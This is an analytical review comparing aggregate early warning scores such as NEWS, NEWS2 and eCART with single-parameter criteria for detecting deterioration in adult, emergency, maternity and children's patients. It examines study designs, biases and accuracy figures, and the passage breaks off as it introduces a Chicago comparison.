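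For *Medical emergency team activation*, Tirkkonen, Olkkola and colleagues (2014) measured patients' vital signs themselves instead of using stored records. They included every adult ward patient at a Finnish university hospital on two separate days, except those whose doctors had already limited their treatment, for a total of 615 patients. They then compared the odds of harm in patients who did and did not trigger each rule, adjusting for differences such as age and other illnesses. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups had the same odds after adjustment.

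| Outcome | Hospital's single-parameter criteria | NEWS of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse event in hospital | 1.87 (0.55–6.30) | 7.45 (2.39–23.3) |
| Death within 30 days | 2.13 (0.79–5.72) | 11.4 (4.40–29.6) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Tirkkonen and colleagues concluded that the single-parameter criteria could not detect high-risk patients, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Both intervals for those criteria include 1, which would mean no association, and a fivefold increase in the odds. The study supports the view that NEWS is the better guide to risk, but with only 615 patients it cannot show that the single-parameter criteria are useless.

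### Why one study found no advantage for NEWS

The main exception is *Comparison of the Between the Flags calling criteria to the MEWS, NEWS* (Green, Lander and colleagues, 2018), which used records of all patients admitted to five US hospitals between 2008 and 2013. NEWS had a higher AUROC than BTF, 0.718 against 0.663, but at thresholds with about the same specificity as BTF's zones, it detected the same number of adverse events or fewer. BTF's red zone had a specificity of 95.0%, about the same as a NEWS of 5 or more. Its yellow zone had a specificity of only 27.5%, about the same as a NEWS of 2 or more.

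One possible explanation is missing data. NEWS gives 2 points to any patient receiving extra oxygen, so if staff don't record the oxygen, the patient's total is 2 points too low. Campbell, Conway and colleagues, in *Predicting clinical deterioration with Q-ADDS compared to NEWS, Between the Flags* (2020), report that only one of the hospitals in the earlier study reliably recorded oxygen. They ran their own comparison at one hospital, the University of Chicago's, on 224,912 admissions and more than five million sets of vital signs. Patients were included if they had at least one complete set of vital signs and one record of how much oxygen they were receiving. The outcome was death on the ward or a direct move to intensive care within 24 hours.

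Here NEWS did better at the emergency level. The paper's abstract and tables disagree on some figures, and these come from the tables:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of sets that trigger | Share of admissions that trigger at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTF red zone | 19% | 96% | 4% | 27% |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 24% | 97% | 3% | 19% |
| BTF yellow zone | 66% | 56% | 44% | 91% |
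| NEWS of 5 or more | 44% | 88% | 12% | 44% |

NEWS detected more bad outcomes than the red zone criteria and produced fewer alerts (186,799 against 217,210). About 8.4% of NEWS alerts came before a bad outcome, compared with 5.7% of red zone alerts. The gap in sensitivity is 5 percentage points, less than half the gap in Portsmouth. The lower NEWS trigger and the yellow zone are harder to compare, because the yellow zone has much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity. The yellow zone is so broad that 91% of patients entered it during their stay.

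The specificities also fit the oxygen explanation. BTF's red zone had nearly the same specificity in both studies, but a NEWS of 5 had a specificity of about 95% across the five hospitals and only 88% in Chicago. Missing oxygen points would produce this pattern by keeping many totals below 5. A different mix of patients could also produce it. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) measured a specificity of 94.5% at the same threshold at seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States. However, Campbell and colleagues state that their patients resembled those in the multi-hospital data.

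NEWS thresholds are whole numbers, which may also have hidden some of the difference. In Portsmouth, raising the threshold from 6 to 7 increased specificity by 2.2 percentage points and cut sensitivity by 11.5, so about five percentage points of sensitivity were lost for each one of specificity gained. If the NEWS threshold in the five-hospital study was even one percentage point more specific than the red zone, the comparison could have hidden a NEWS advantage of several percentage points in sensitivity.

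NEWS had the higher AUROC in a study where it caught no more events, partly because the AUROC favours a rule with more levels. For the Chicago data, Campbell and colleagues published AUROCs of 0.73 for NEWS and 0.64 for BTF. BTF has two cutoffs, and joining its two points on the curve with straight lines gives the published 0.64. If NEWS had only its two official thresholds of 5 and 7, the same calculation would give about 0.67. Roughly two-thirds of the gap therefore disappears when both rules have two cutoffs.

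A different pair of cutoffs would change the 0.67, but the calculation is a good reason not to read AUROC differences as differences in what ward staff would experience. The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' figures, which are based on the highest BTF zone in each stay. If their patients were like Chicago's, nearly all of them reached the yellow zone, so almost all of the system's ability to tell patients apart would come from the red zone.

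Missing oxygen readings are the most likely main reason for Green and colleagues' result, though imprecise matching may also have contributed. If so, the advantage of NEWS depends on staff recording a full set of observations. A hospital where staff often skip readings may gain little by replacing its single-parameter limits with a score.

### Limits of stored records

All of these studies applied rules to patients whom staff were already treating, and treatment changes the outcomes that the rules are meant to predict. Suppose 40 patients on a ward would deteriorate without help, and a rule flags 20 of them along with 80 others. Its true sensitivity is 50% and its true positive predictive value is 20%. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent deterioration in five of the 20, the records contain 35 bad outcomes, 15 of them flagged. The rule then appears to have a sensitivity of 43% and a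 positive predictive value of 15%, because the five patients whom staff helped are counted as false alarms.

This error makes whichever rule the staff were using look worse than it is. If nurses in Portsmouth acted on early warning scores, as seems likely in a hospital that had developed one, the error would have affected NEWS more than the lists. Smith and colleagues assumed that all patients received equally good treatment, which no one can check from vital signs alone.

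Transfers to intensive care create the opposite problem, because staff may order them partly in response to a high score. The score then predicts a transfer that it helped to cause. Transfers made up 37% of the bad outcomes in Portsmouth, and in Edelson and colleagues' study about 79% of the patients who deteriorated had moved from a ward to intensive care. Hospitals also differ in how readily they admit patients to intensive care, which is one reason the same score can have an AUROC of 0.88 in Portsmouth and 0.73 in Chicago.

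Counting only deaths avoids this circularity, and NEWS still performs better. In Portsmouth, a NEWS of 6 caught 65.4% of the observation sets that came before a death, compared with 49.9% for the Bellomo list at almost the same specificity. In Chicago, the AUROC for death was 0.88 for NEWS and 0.78 for BTF. But death is also a flawed outcome, because some patients were already dying when they triggered the rule, and their doctors had agreed not to attempt resuscitation. The Portsmouth data include such patients, although the researchers left out those with no observations in their last 24 hours. An alert may achieve nothing for a patient whom nobody intends to send to intensive care, but it still counts as a success in the statistics.

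Accuracy figures also don't measure whether staff already knew a patient was deteriorating. In a study of hospitalized children, Winter (2019) found that in 90% of deteriorations a clinician had noted the change or stepped up care before the score's first alert. Edelson and colleagues say they do not know how many of the patients flagged in their study were already causing concern. A slightly less accurate rule that catches patients nurses overlook could be more useful than one that flags patients they already know about.

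The computer also applies each rule perfectly, whereas staff may add the points wrongly or decide against calling a doctor at night. The studies leave out calls that staff make because they are worried, and the Chicago comparison omits the changes that doctors make to the limits for individual patients. A hospital therefore can't use the Chicago alert counts to predict how many calls its teams would receive.

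The evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Edelson and Churpek co-wrote the five-hospital study, the Chicago study, the study of 1.5 million stays and the 2024 comparison, and at least two of these used the Chicago hospital's records. Together, the four studies are therefore weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. Edelson and Churpek have a financial interest in a competing score, eCART, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour NEWS over BTF. Smith's team did have ties to NEWS. The two groups had different interests, so it is reassuring that both found NEWS more accurate overall than single limits.

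NEWS not only adds up points but also uses more information than the lists. It gives points for mild abnormalities, such as a pulse of 91, and for oxygen treatment, which most lists use only as a condition on the saturation limit. The head-to-head studies cannot separate the effect of adding up points from the effect of this extra information. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the information used matters more than the limits chosen. They tested four versions of Q-ADDS, an Australian score that also has single-parameter triggers, with different limits for breathing rate and blood pressure, and all four had an AUROC of 0.72.

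### Statistical models that beat both rules

If more information improves accuracy, a computer should do better than either a list or a paper chart. The electronic Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (eCART) is a statistical model that calculates risk from a patient's electronic record, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. It beat both rules in the two studies that tested all three. Across the five US hospitals, its AUROC was 0.801, compared with 0.718 for NEWS and 0.663 for BTF. In Chicago, eCART had a sensitivity of 29% and a specificity of 97% at its emergency threshold. NEWS had a sensitivity of 24% at the same specificity, and BTF's red zone had a sensitivity of 19% at a slightly lower specificity.

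Edelson and colleagues tested a newer version, eCARTv5, on 362,926 hospital stays between 2019 and 2023. They compared it with NEWS, NEWS2, an older and simpler points score called MEWS, and two commercial AI scores, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. They included no single-parameter rule. To make the comparison fair, they set each score at the threshold whose specificity was closest to that of a NEWS of 7:

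| Score | AUROC | Specificity | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 98.4% | 42.5% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 98.2% | 30.5% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 98.5% | 31.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 98.4% | 27.9% | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 98.4% | 24.2% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 98.5% | 27.6% | 16.9% |

Over whole hospital stays, eCART at this threshold would have caught 1,473 more deteriorating patients than NEWS while flagging 4,809 fewer patients overall. At a lower threshold, where both scores caught about half of the observations that came before a bad outcome, eCART alerted on 3.3% of observations and NEWS on 6.0%. The AUROCs of the two versions of NEWS did not differ significantly at any hospital, so the 2017 changes did not noticeably improve how the score ranked patients.

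The model uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. This lets the weight of one reading depend on the others, unlike in a fixed points table. The model also uses dozens of inputs that a points chart lacks, many of them trends. Two of the most influential are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure over the previous 24 hours. A model that uses a patient's history can avoid repeated alarms for someone whose readings are always abnormal, such as a patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat.

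Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, which makes eCART, and the Chicago paper discloses that Edelson and Churpek had a patent pending on this kind of algorithm. However, the ranking was broadly consistent across the seven campuses, with eCART first at all of them. eCART also left staff time to respond. For half of the deteriorating patients, its first high-risk alert came at least 11 hours before the event, compared with 8 hours for NEWS.

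The other two AI scores did no better than a chart a nurse can fill in by hand. At these matched thresholds, the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available AI score of this kind, gave no warning for 46% of the patients who deteriorated, compared with 33% for NEWS. Staff could see both commercial scores during the study, which may have affected the scores' results, although the pattern was similar at campuses with and without automatic alerts to the response team's phones.

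## Settings and studies where single criteria do as well or better

Most of the adult ward studies tested both kinds of rule on the vital signs that NEWS uses, and many looked at outcomes up to a day later. Supporters of single-parameter criteria can object that such tests leave out the main advantages of these criteria. A list of criteria can include signs that don't fit easily on a points chart, such as laboured breathing. A nurse can act on one alarming sign without waiting for a full set of readings. A patient with one failing organ can be in immediate danger while the total score stays low. A hospital can also set different limits for patients such as pregnant women, whose normal readings differ from those of other adults.

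### Calling on any one of 14 signs

The boldest claim for single criteria comes from a federal hospital in North Chicago. Staff there call for help as soon as a patient shows any one of 14 warning signs, and an intensive care nurse and doctor reach the bedside within 10 minutes. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, reviewed 182 calls from July 2022 to August 2023 and estimated each patient's NEWS at the time:

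| Estimated NEWS | All calls | Calls that led to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 158 (86.8%) | 46 (79.3%) |
| 5–6 | 14 (7.7%) | 6 (10.3%) |
| 7 or more | 10 (5.5%) | 6 (10.3%) |

After the call, 122 of the 182 patients (67%) moved to a higher level of care. Gazmuri and colleagues conclude that their system outperformed NEWS, because a hospital that waited for a NEWS of 7 would have sent the team to only 10 of them.

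That figure is far too low because of how Gazmuri and colleagues estimated NEWS. They gave points only for the sign or signs that had prompted the call and counted every other reading as normal. Suppose a nurse calls only because a patient is breathing 38 times a minute, but the patient also has a pulse of 115, a systolic pressure of 98 and a temperature of 38.5°C. The true NEWS is 8, but this method gives 3. A single sign could add at most 5 points, for low oxygen saturation together with extra oxygen. Only one sign prompted 137 of the 182 calls, so those patients could not have reached 7 however ill they were. Gazmuri and colleagues gave each triggering sign its maximum points, which they describe as a bias in favour of NEWS, but this cannot make up for leaving out the other readings.

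Hospitals that calculated the score from full readings found much higher scores. *Predictive powers of the Modified Early Warning Score* (Ahn, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that 69% of 6,729 patients in Seoul had a NEWS of 7 or more when the team was called, either by an automatic screen with single-parameter limits or by a worried member of staff. *Prognostic accuracy of the Hamilton Early Warning Score (HEWS)* (Fernando, Fox-Robichaud and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62% of 5,491 patients had a NEWS2 of 5 or more in Ottawa, where staff called the team based on a list of criteria or their own concern. The North Chicago estimate for a score of 5 or more is 13%. Patients there may really have had lower scores, since the list of criteria is broad and the team also covers a nursing home, but the true share above 7 was probably well over 5.5%.

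### The problem with studying only patients who triggered a call

Even a correct NEWS for each patient would not have shown which rule is more accurate, because the study includes only patients for whom staff had already called the team. Suppose that 40 patients on a ward deteriorate. A list flags 20 of them, and a score flags 26, including 12 of the same patients. The score is more sensitive. But a researcher who studies only the patients flagged by the list will find that the list caught all 20 and the score only 12. In a sample of only the patients flagged by the score, the list would seem to catch just 12 of 26. The researcher also can't calculate specificity from either sample, because both leave out the patients who stayed well and triggered nothing.

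This kind of selection also lowers the AUROC. *The predictive power of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (Thorén, Joelsson-Alm and colleagues, 2021) studied 898 patients whom emergency teams had assessed in 26 Swedish hospitals. The AUROC of NEWS for death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours was 0.62, well below the 0.83 that Edelson and colleagues found across all hospital stays. Ahn and colleagues found 0.60 for death within 28 days. Separating sick patients from well ones, which is mostly what the score has to do on an ordinary ward, is easier than distinguishing among sick patients who have already triggered a call. The team's treatment also changes what happens to patients after the call. A low AUROC in this group is a reason not to use NEWS to decide who needs intensive care after a call, but it is not evidence that NEWS is a bad trigger for calls.

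The finding that 67% of patients moved to a higher level of care is also weaker evidence than it seems. It includes 57 patients who went to the emergency department, mostly from the nursing home, whose residents may go there just to get a full examination. The share who went to intensive care was 32%, close to the 34% in Seoul and the 37% within 24 hours in Sweden. In North Chicago, the intensive care team both runs the calling system and decides who is transferred, so the transfers aren't an independent check on the calls.

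Gazmuri and colleagues also credit their system with a low rate of cardiac arrest, 0.8 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 1.4 to 11.8 in a study of 101 veterans' hospitals. Their rate is based on only three arrests in 3,554 admissions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000, and overlaps the lower end of the comparison range. All three happened in intensive care, so no ward patient arrested, which is a good record. But they didn't compare the rate with one from a period when the hospital used another trigger, and other hospitals differ in patients, staffing and other ways. The data therefore cannot support the paper's conclusion that the system markedly reduced arrests.

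The comparison also used the US Veterans Health Administration's version of NEWS, under which staff should not act on a single 3-point reading alone. Under the Royal College of Physicians' rules, such a reading, called a red score, would have required a ward doctor to urgently see some of the patients the study counts as low risk.

### Signs that NEWS leaves out

In the study's 182 calls, staff acted on 245 warning signs, 116 of which (47.3%) have no equivalent in NEWS. The second most common sign, after a change in mental status, was "condition of concern". The list also includes the hospital's own scale for how hard a patient is working to breathe. A chart that records only the breathing rate will not show when a patient is breathing at a normal rate but with great effort.

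A larger study supports the value of such signs. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,581 patients for whom staff at a Californian hospital had called a rapid response team. It combined eight observations that need no equipment, including jaundice, cold skin, distressed breathing and slow return of colour to a pressed fingertip. The combination predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for NEWS. Just four of the signs together also did better than NEWS. Of the 520 patients with none of the four, two died within a day (0.4%), compared with 116 of the 857 patients with two or more (13.5%).

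These patients had also already triggered a call, and 93% had a NEWS of at least 5, so the study has the same selection problem. The researchers tested their model on the same patients they used to fit it, which tends to overstate how well a model performs. The model also adds up weighted signs, as a score does, and the hospital's own rule made a call mandatory only when a patient had at least two of eight signs. Broader observations may well improve a trigger, but hospitals can add them to a score as easily as to a list of criteria.

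There is less evidence on speed. Gazmuri and colleagues argue that NEWS is slow because the computer calculates it only after staff have entered the readings. A nurse with a list can call at once and can't make a mistake adding up points. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure the time from the first abnormal sign to the call under either system. The 10-minute limit applies to how fast help arrives after a call, and a hospital could set the same limit for calls that a score triggers.

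### Emergency departments

*NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) is a fairer comparison because it applies both rules to the same complete readings. It covers 1,586 of the most urgent medical patients in an Oslo emergency department. The hospital's single-parameter criteria used extreme limits, such as a breathing rate below 8 or above 40, a pulse below 35 or above 130, or a Glasgow Coma Scale score below 9. The outcomes were death in hospital or within 30 days, admission to intensive care, and critical care in the emergency department, such as putting in a breathing tube or giving drugs to raise blood pressure.

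| Rule | AUROC, death | Adjusted odds ratio, death | AUROC, critical care | Adjusted odds ratio, critical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's single-parameter criteria | 0.57 | 1.69 (1.05–2.71) | 0.69 | 3.27 (2.49–4.29) |
| NEWS2 of 5 or more | 0.62 | 1.77 (1.00–3.12) | 0.69 | 2.52 (1.86–3.41) |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 0.62 | 1.64 (1.01–2.67) | 0.68 | 2.26 (1.72–2.96) |

Both rules had AUROCs below 0.7 for every outcome, including intensive care, so neither predicted well at a single cutoff. The full NEWS2 scale did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.69 for death and 0.76 for critical care. The figures are low partly because the study excluded everyone whom staff had judged less urgent.

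According to the paper's abstract, the single-parameter system had the strongest association with death, but the results don't support this. A NEWS2 of 5 or more had a slightly higher odds ratio and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.050), and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Both NEWS2 thresholds in the table had a significantly higher AUROC for death than the single-parameter system. Among all patients in the study, a NEWS2 of 7 or more flagged 73% of those who died and 38% of survivors, while the single criteria flagged 51% and 29%. The odds ratios are even harder to interpret because they were adjusted for team response and intensive care, which can follow from a trigger.

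Single criteria did better at identifying patients who needed critical care straight away. The published figures imply a sensitivity of about 54% and a specificity of 83%, compared with 64% and 72% for a NEWS2 of 7 or more. The single criteria caught fewer of these patients, but about 65% of the patients they flagged received critical care, compared with 58% for NEWS2. Some of the agreement between the single criteria and critical care may be circular, because the hospital used the same criteria to send patients to resuscitation rooms, where a full team was ready to give that care. Engebretsen and colleagues adjusted for the team's presence, but can't have removed its influence entirely.

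The researchers concluded that the hospital's criteria were acceptable for summoning a team, and suggested that a NEWS2 of 5 or more could be considered as an additional trigger because of its link with intensive care. The study suggests that the two rules work about equally well for summoning a team.

NEWS2 misses many emergency department patients who need time-critical treatment, and single vital-sign limits do little to identify them. In *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025) examined 3,990 attendances in Sheffield, England, where 164 patients needed time-critical treatment. A NEWS2 of 5 or more identified only 85 of them. Most of the patients who needed emergency surgery, or who had an open fracture or a limb-threatening injury, scored 4 or less.

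In the Sheffield data, adding a single-parameter trigger (any red score, meaning 3 points for one vital sign) to a threshold of 7 caught 26 more patients who needed urgent treatment, with 283 more false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 5 instead caught 23 more, with 148 more false alarms. Of the 79 patients who needed urgent treatment but scored below 5, 13 had a red score. Staff had to recognize the danger to the other 66 from something else, such as the injury.

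### Maternity wards

The best evidence for single criteria comes from maternity wards. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* (Arnolds, Carey and colleagues, 2022) tested six tools on the records of 19,611 pregnant or postpartum patients at the University of Chicago. Forty-three went to intensive care or died within 24 hours of a ward observation. The Maternal Early Warning Criteria (MEWC) trigger a call when any one sign is past its limit. Two other maternity tools, MEOWS and MEWT, trigger one for either one severe abnormality or two mild ones.

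| Tool | What triggers an alert | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEOWS | one severe or two mild signs | 61% | 87% | 0.74 |
| MEWC | any one limit | 53% | 89% | 0.71 |
| NEWS | total of 4 or more | 43% | 92% | 0.72 |
| MEWT | one severe or two mild signs | 31% | 98% | 0.65 |

MEWC's sensitivity was 10 percentage points higher than that of NEWS, and its specificity was 3 points lower. Lowering the NEWS threshold from 5 to 4 raised sensitivity by only 9 points and reduced specificity by about 5, so MEWC probably did better than NEWS would at the same false alarm rate. The AUROCs support this, because MEWC nearly matched NEWS despite having only one cutoff. Arnolds and colleagues concluded that a hospital already using MEWC or MEWT would probably lose accuracy if it switched to NEWS.

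The likely reason is where the tools set their limits. Normal readings in pregnancy differ from those of other adults, and the maternity tools allow for this. High blood pressure is also a particular danger in pregnancy. Of the women who deteriorated, 28% had a hypertensive disorder, compared with 6% of the others, and their median systolic pressure was higher (127 against 117). NEWS gives points for low pressure but none for high pressure until it reaches 220, so it gives some of these women fewer points than women at lower risk.

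The limits seem to matter more than the kind of rule. MEOWS and MEWT combine signs in the same way, but MEOWS caught twice the share of bad outcomes and gave many more false alarms. One sign can also provide most of the information. Breathing rate alone had an AUROC of 0.72 for predicting deterioration, the same as NEWS. Pulse alone had an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting infection, higher than any of the six tools, including the statistical model eCART.

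These figures depend on 43 women at one hospital, so a few different cases could change the tools' ranking. The researchers also had to leave out the subjective parts of the maternity tools, such as a persistent headache in a woman with pre-eclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy). Including them might have widened the maternity tools' lead or added false alarms.

### Children's wards

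Children also have different normal ranges, which change as they grow, but single criteria have generally done worse for them. *Predicting transfers to intensive care in children using CEWT* (McCaffery, Carey and colleagues, 2024) compared three bedside tools on 50,815 admissions to a Chicago children's hospital. Two of them, the Children's Early Warning Tool (CEWT) from Queensland, Australia, and the Bedside Paediatric Early Warning Score (Bedside PEWS), add up points, though CEWT also has a single-parameter emergency trigger. The third was the children's version of Between the Flags.

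For a move to intensive care within 12 hours, Between the Flags had the lowest AUROC, at 0.66 in 2009–2017, compared with 0.74 for CEWT and 0.76 for Bedside PEWS. In 2018–2019, the gap was also clear at comparable alert levels:

| Alert level | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Share of observations that trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the Flags, red zone or three yellow signs | 43% | 84% | 3% | 17% |
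| Bedside PEWS of 5 or more | 53% | 89% | 5% | 12% |
| CEWT of 4 or more | 40% | 94% | 8% | 6% |

Bedside PEWS caught more of the transfers than Between the Flags and produced fewer alerts. CEWT caught slightly fewer, with about a third as many alerts. The hospital had used another points score to guide transfers since 2013, which may have helped the two scores a little. The researchers also left out signs of respiratory distress and slow capillary refill because they could not extract them reliably from the records. Several of the researchers work for Queensland's health department, and CEWT was Queensland's tool, but Bedside PEWS was not, and it also did better than Between the Flags.

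British data support the same conclusion. *The Score Matters* (Chapman, Wray and colleagues, 2017) tested 18 children's systems on 297 emergencies at a specialist hospital, and the six single-parameter systems had the six lowest AUROCs. Ranking by AUROC puts yes-or-no rules at a disadvantage because they have only one cutoff, and the tools compared also used different signs and limits.

Under the Melbourne Activation Criteria, staff call a team if a child has any one of a list of signs. The Cardiff and Vale score uses almost the same list, with some limits changed, but gives one point for each sign. *Validity and effectiveness of paediatric early warning systems*, a 2019 review by Trubey, Huang and colleagues, includes results for both on the same 1,000 children in Wales. The Melbourne criteria had a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 83.2%. Requiring two points on the Cardiff score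 gave 69.5% and 89.9%, so the false alarm rate fell from 16.8% to 10.1% with no loss of sensitivity. However, only 16 of the children had a bad outcome, so the sensitivities are very uncertain.

A hospital that counts abnormal signs can still choose to call for help when only one is present. In Chapman and colleagues' data, the Melbourne criteria caught 93% of the emergencies but flagged 51% of the comparison children, while a Cardiff score of 3 caught 80% and flagged 14%. A hospital that could handle the extra calls might reasonably prefer the Melbourne criteria for their higher sensitivity.

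### What might explain the exceptions

The best-supported explanation for the maternity results is that pregnancy changes the normal range of vital signs. This explains why maternity-specific limits work better than general ones, but not why single criteria should work better than an aggregate score. Children's tools also adjust their limits, for age, and aggregate scores still performed better there. None of these studies compared a full aggregate score using pregnancy-specific ranges with single criteria using the same limits.

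Single criteria might also do better over short time windows, though the evidence is mixed. In Oslo they were best at predicting treatment in the emergency department and worst at predicting later deaths, which fits the idea that one extreme reading signals an immediate need while a high total score reflects how ill someone is overall. But Between the Flags did clearly worse in the children's study, which covered only the next 12 hours.

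Engebretsen and colleagues suggest that many of their patients had trouble in only one organ, which would limit their NEWS2 scores. Poisoning, for example, was the main diagnosis for 244 patients, only two of whom died. Someone unconscious after an overdose, with otherwise normal readings, scores just 3 on NEWS2 but may need a breathing tube at once. This matches the theory that separate limits do better when one signal changes a lot and the others don't. The researchers' explanation is still conjecture, because they did not compare the rules separately in patients with one failing organ and patients with several.

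Incomplete readings should also favour a list. In Oslo, the researchers excluded about four in ten of the 2,720 eligible patients, mostly because at least one NEWS2 reading was missing, and did not test either rule on those patients. In the Welsh data, 56% of the children's records lacked at least one item. The researchers counted missing items as normal, and the score still produced fewer false alarms than the list.

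## Studies that change one part of a rule, and rules that combine both

NEWS differs from a list of limits in several ways at once, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters most. Researchers in Portsmouth partly addressed this by changing one part of NEWS at a time and testing the original and changed versions on the same records.

### Counting abnormal signs instead of grading them

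Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues removed grading from 36 published scores to find out how much it adds (*Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning*, 2015). Any sign that earned points in the original earned 1 point in the new version, and normal signs still earned 0. Staff using such a score would only have to count the abnormal signs. In Binary NEWS, a pulse of 92 and a pulse of 150 both count as 1, and the highest possible total is 7 (six vital signs plus extra oxygen).

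If staff call at a NEWS of 5 or a Binary NEWS count of 3, each score can flag patients that the other doesn't. A patient with a pulse of 95, a temperature of 38.2°C and an oxygen saturation of 95% has three slightly abnormal signs and scores 3 on both, so only Binary NEWS flags this patient. A patient with a pulse of 135 and a breathing rate of 22 has a NEWS of 5 but a Binary NEWS count of 2, so only NEWS flags this patient.

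The researchers tested the scores on about 1.56 million complete sets of observations from 68,576 hospital stays. A count of 3 on Binary NEWS came closest to a NEWS of 5:

| Measure | NEWS of 5 or more | Binary NEWS of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of observation sets that trigger | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| Share of stays that trigger at least once | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Patients who trigger per day | 118 | 145 |
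| Share of bad outcomes with an alert in the 24 hours before | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| Sensitivity, one set per stay | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| Specificity, one set per stay | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The count gave warning of as many bad outcomes as NEWS, but with 15% more alerts and 23% more patients to see each day. In random samples with one set of observations per stay, the false alarm rate was 7.1% for the count and 5.8% for NEWS. Grading therefore helps mainly by reducing false alarms.

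The loss was small compared with the differences between scores. In the analysis of all observations, Binary NEWS separated high-risk from low-risk patients significantly better than the graded version of every other score tested. Grading can even make a score less accurate if the points are wrong. One score gave up to 9 points for age, and its binary version was more accurate than the original, probably because the age points didn't match the real risk in Portsmouth.

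Jarvis and colleagues conclude that scores get most of their power from how they define normal and abnormal readings. This is reasonable, but Binary NEWS also uses the same signs as NEWS, and all the scores in the study already combined several signs. The experiment shows that severity adds little once a rule counts abnormalities, but it does not measure how much the counting adds.

The Welsh children's data come closer to doing that. Requiring two abnormal signs instead of one reduced false alarms without reducing sensitivity, although very few of the children had a bad outcome. Together, the two studies suggest that a score's ability to tell patients apart comes mostly from counting abnormalities and less from grading their severity. One likely reason is that a patient with one very abnormal sign usually has other abnormal signs, so a count indirectly captures much of the severity.

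Binary NEWS might also be easier to use on paper, but the researchers did not test this with staff. Where a computer already adds up the points, switching to a count would only create more work. Portsmouth was using NEWS during the study, so treatment prompted by the score may have made NEWS look slightly less accurate than it was.

### What the red score adds

The red score is a single-parameter rule inside NEWS, so removing it shows what such a rule contributes to an aggregate score. The working party added it by consensus, on clinical grounds. The Portsmouth score, on which they based NEWS, had no such rule. Its designers chose the points so that the total would track the risk of death within 24 hours, and they did not intend 3 points from one sign to indicate more danger than 2 points from one sign and 1 from another.

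Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high* (2015), tested the red score on 942,887 sets of observations from 45,678 hospital stays. They compared calling a doctor at a total of 5 with calling at a total of 5 or any red score:

| Measure | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or a red score |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations per day | 220 | 307 |
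| Patients flagged before a bad outcome, per day | 2.99 (93.6%) | 3.08 (96.3%) |
| Share of deaths flagged | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| Share of cardiac arrests flagged | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Share of unplanned intensive care admissions flagged | 92.2% | 95.1% |

The red score increased escalations by 40% and the number of patients flagged before a bad outcome by 3%. The total alone produced about 74 escalations for each patient flagged. The red score added 87 escalations and 0.09 patients a day, or nearly 1,000 escalations for each additional patient. The biggest gain was for cardiac arrest, the rarest outcome and the one the total predicts worst.

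These figures partly reflect how often nurses take measurements. A patient who is getting worse has many chances to reach a total of 5, so the red score adds few patients whom the total misses. It adds more when one set of measurements per stay is chosen at random, raising sensitivity from 70.5% to 75.2% and the trigger rate from 7.5% to 11.3%. Picking the same number of extra sets at random from those with a total below 5 would have raised sensitivity by only about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the red score. A red score therefore does indicate danger, but triggering on it is much less efficient than triggering on the total.

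The researchers also compared the odds of a bad outcome within 24 hours, taking a total of 5 as the baseline:

| Total | With a red score | Without a red score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 (all totals of 5) | |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Risk roughly doubled with each extra point on the total. At the same total, patients with a red score had slightly higher risk, but the difference was not statistically significant. A total of 5 carried about four times the risk of a total of 3 from a single sign, yet the 2012 rules prescribed the same response for both. Those rules also required staff to call a doctor for a red score with a total of 3, but not for a total of 4 made up of milder abnormalities, which seems riskier (0.41 against 0.25, also not a significant difference).

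A hospital that wants to catch more patients may therefore do better to lower the total score at which staff call for help, as the Sheffield emergency department data also suggest.

The researchers also looked at each sign separately. Only a temperature of 35.0°C or below carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. This could be a chance result, because the study compared six signs across several outcomes. Low temperature is also rare. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that reduced consciousness, which is much more common, may be a more useful warning, although it did not carry a significantly higher risk than a total of 5.

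The study may make red scores look safer than they are. Portsmouth required staff to escalate only at a total of 6 or more, but also encouraged them to call whenever they were worried. One very abnormal reading may worry a nurse more than several mild ones. A problem in one organ is also easier to find and treat than a vague decline in several. If patients with red scores got more help, or more effective help, fewer of them would have had a bad outcome. The records don't include treatment, so nobody can measure this effect.

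American data suggest that the extra workload, at least, isn't peculiar to Portsmouth. Campbell and colleagues ran the same comparison on their Chicago records:

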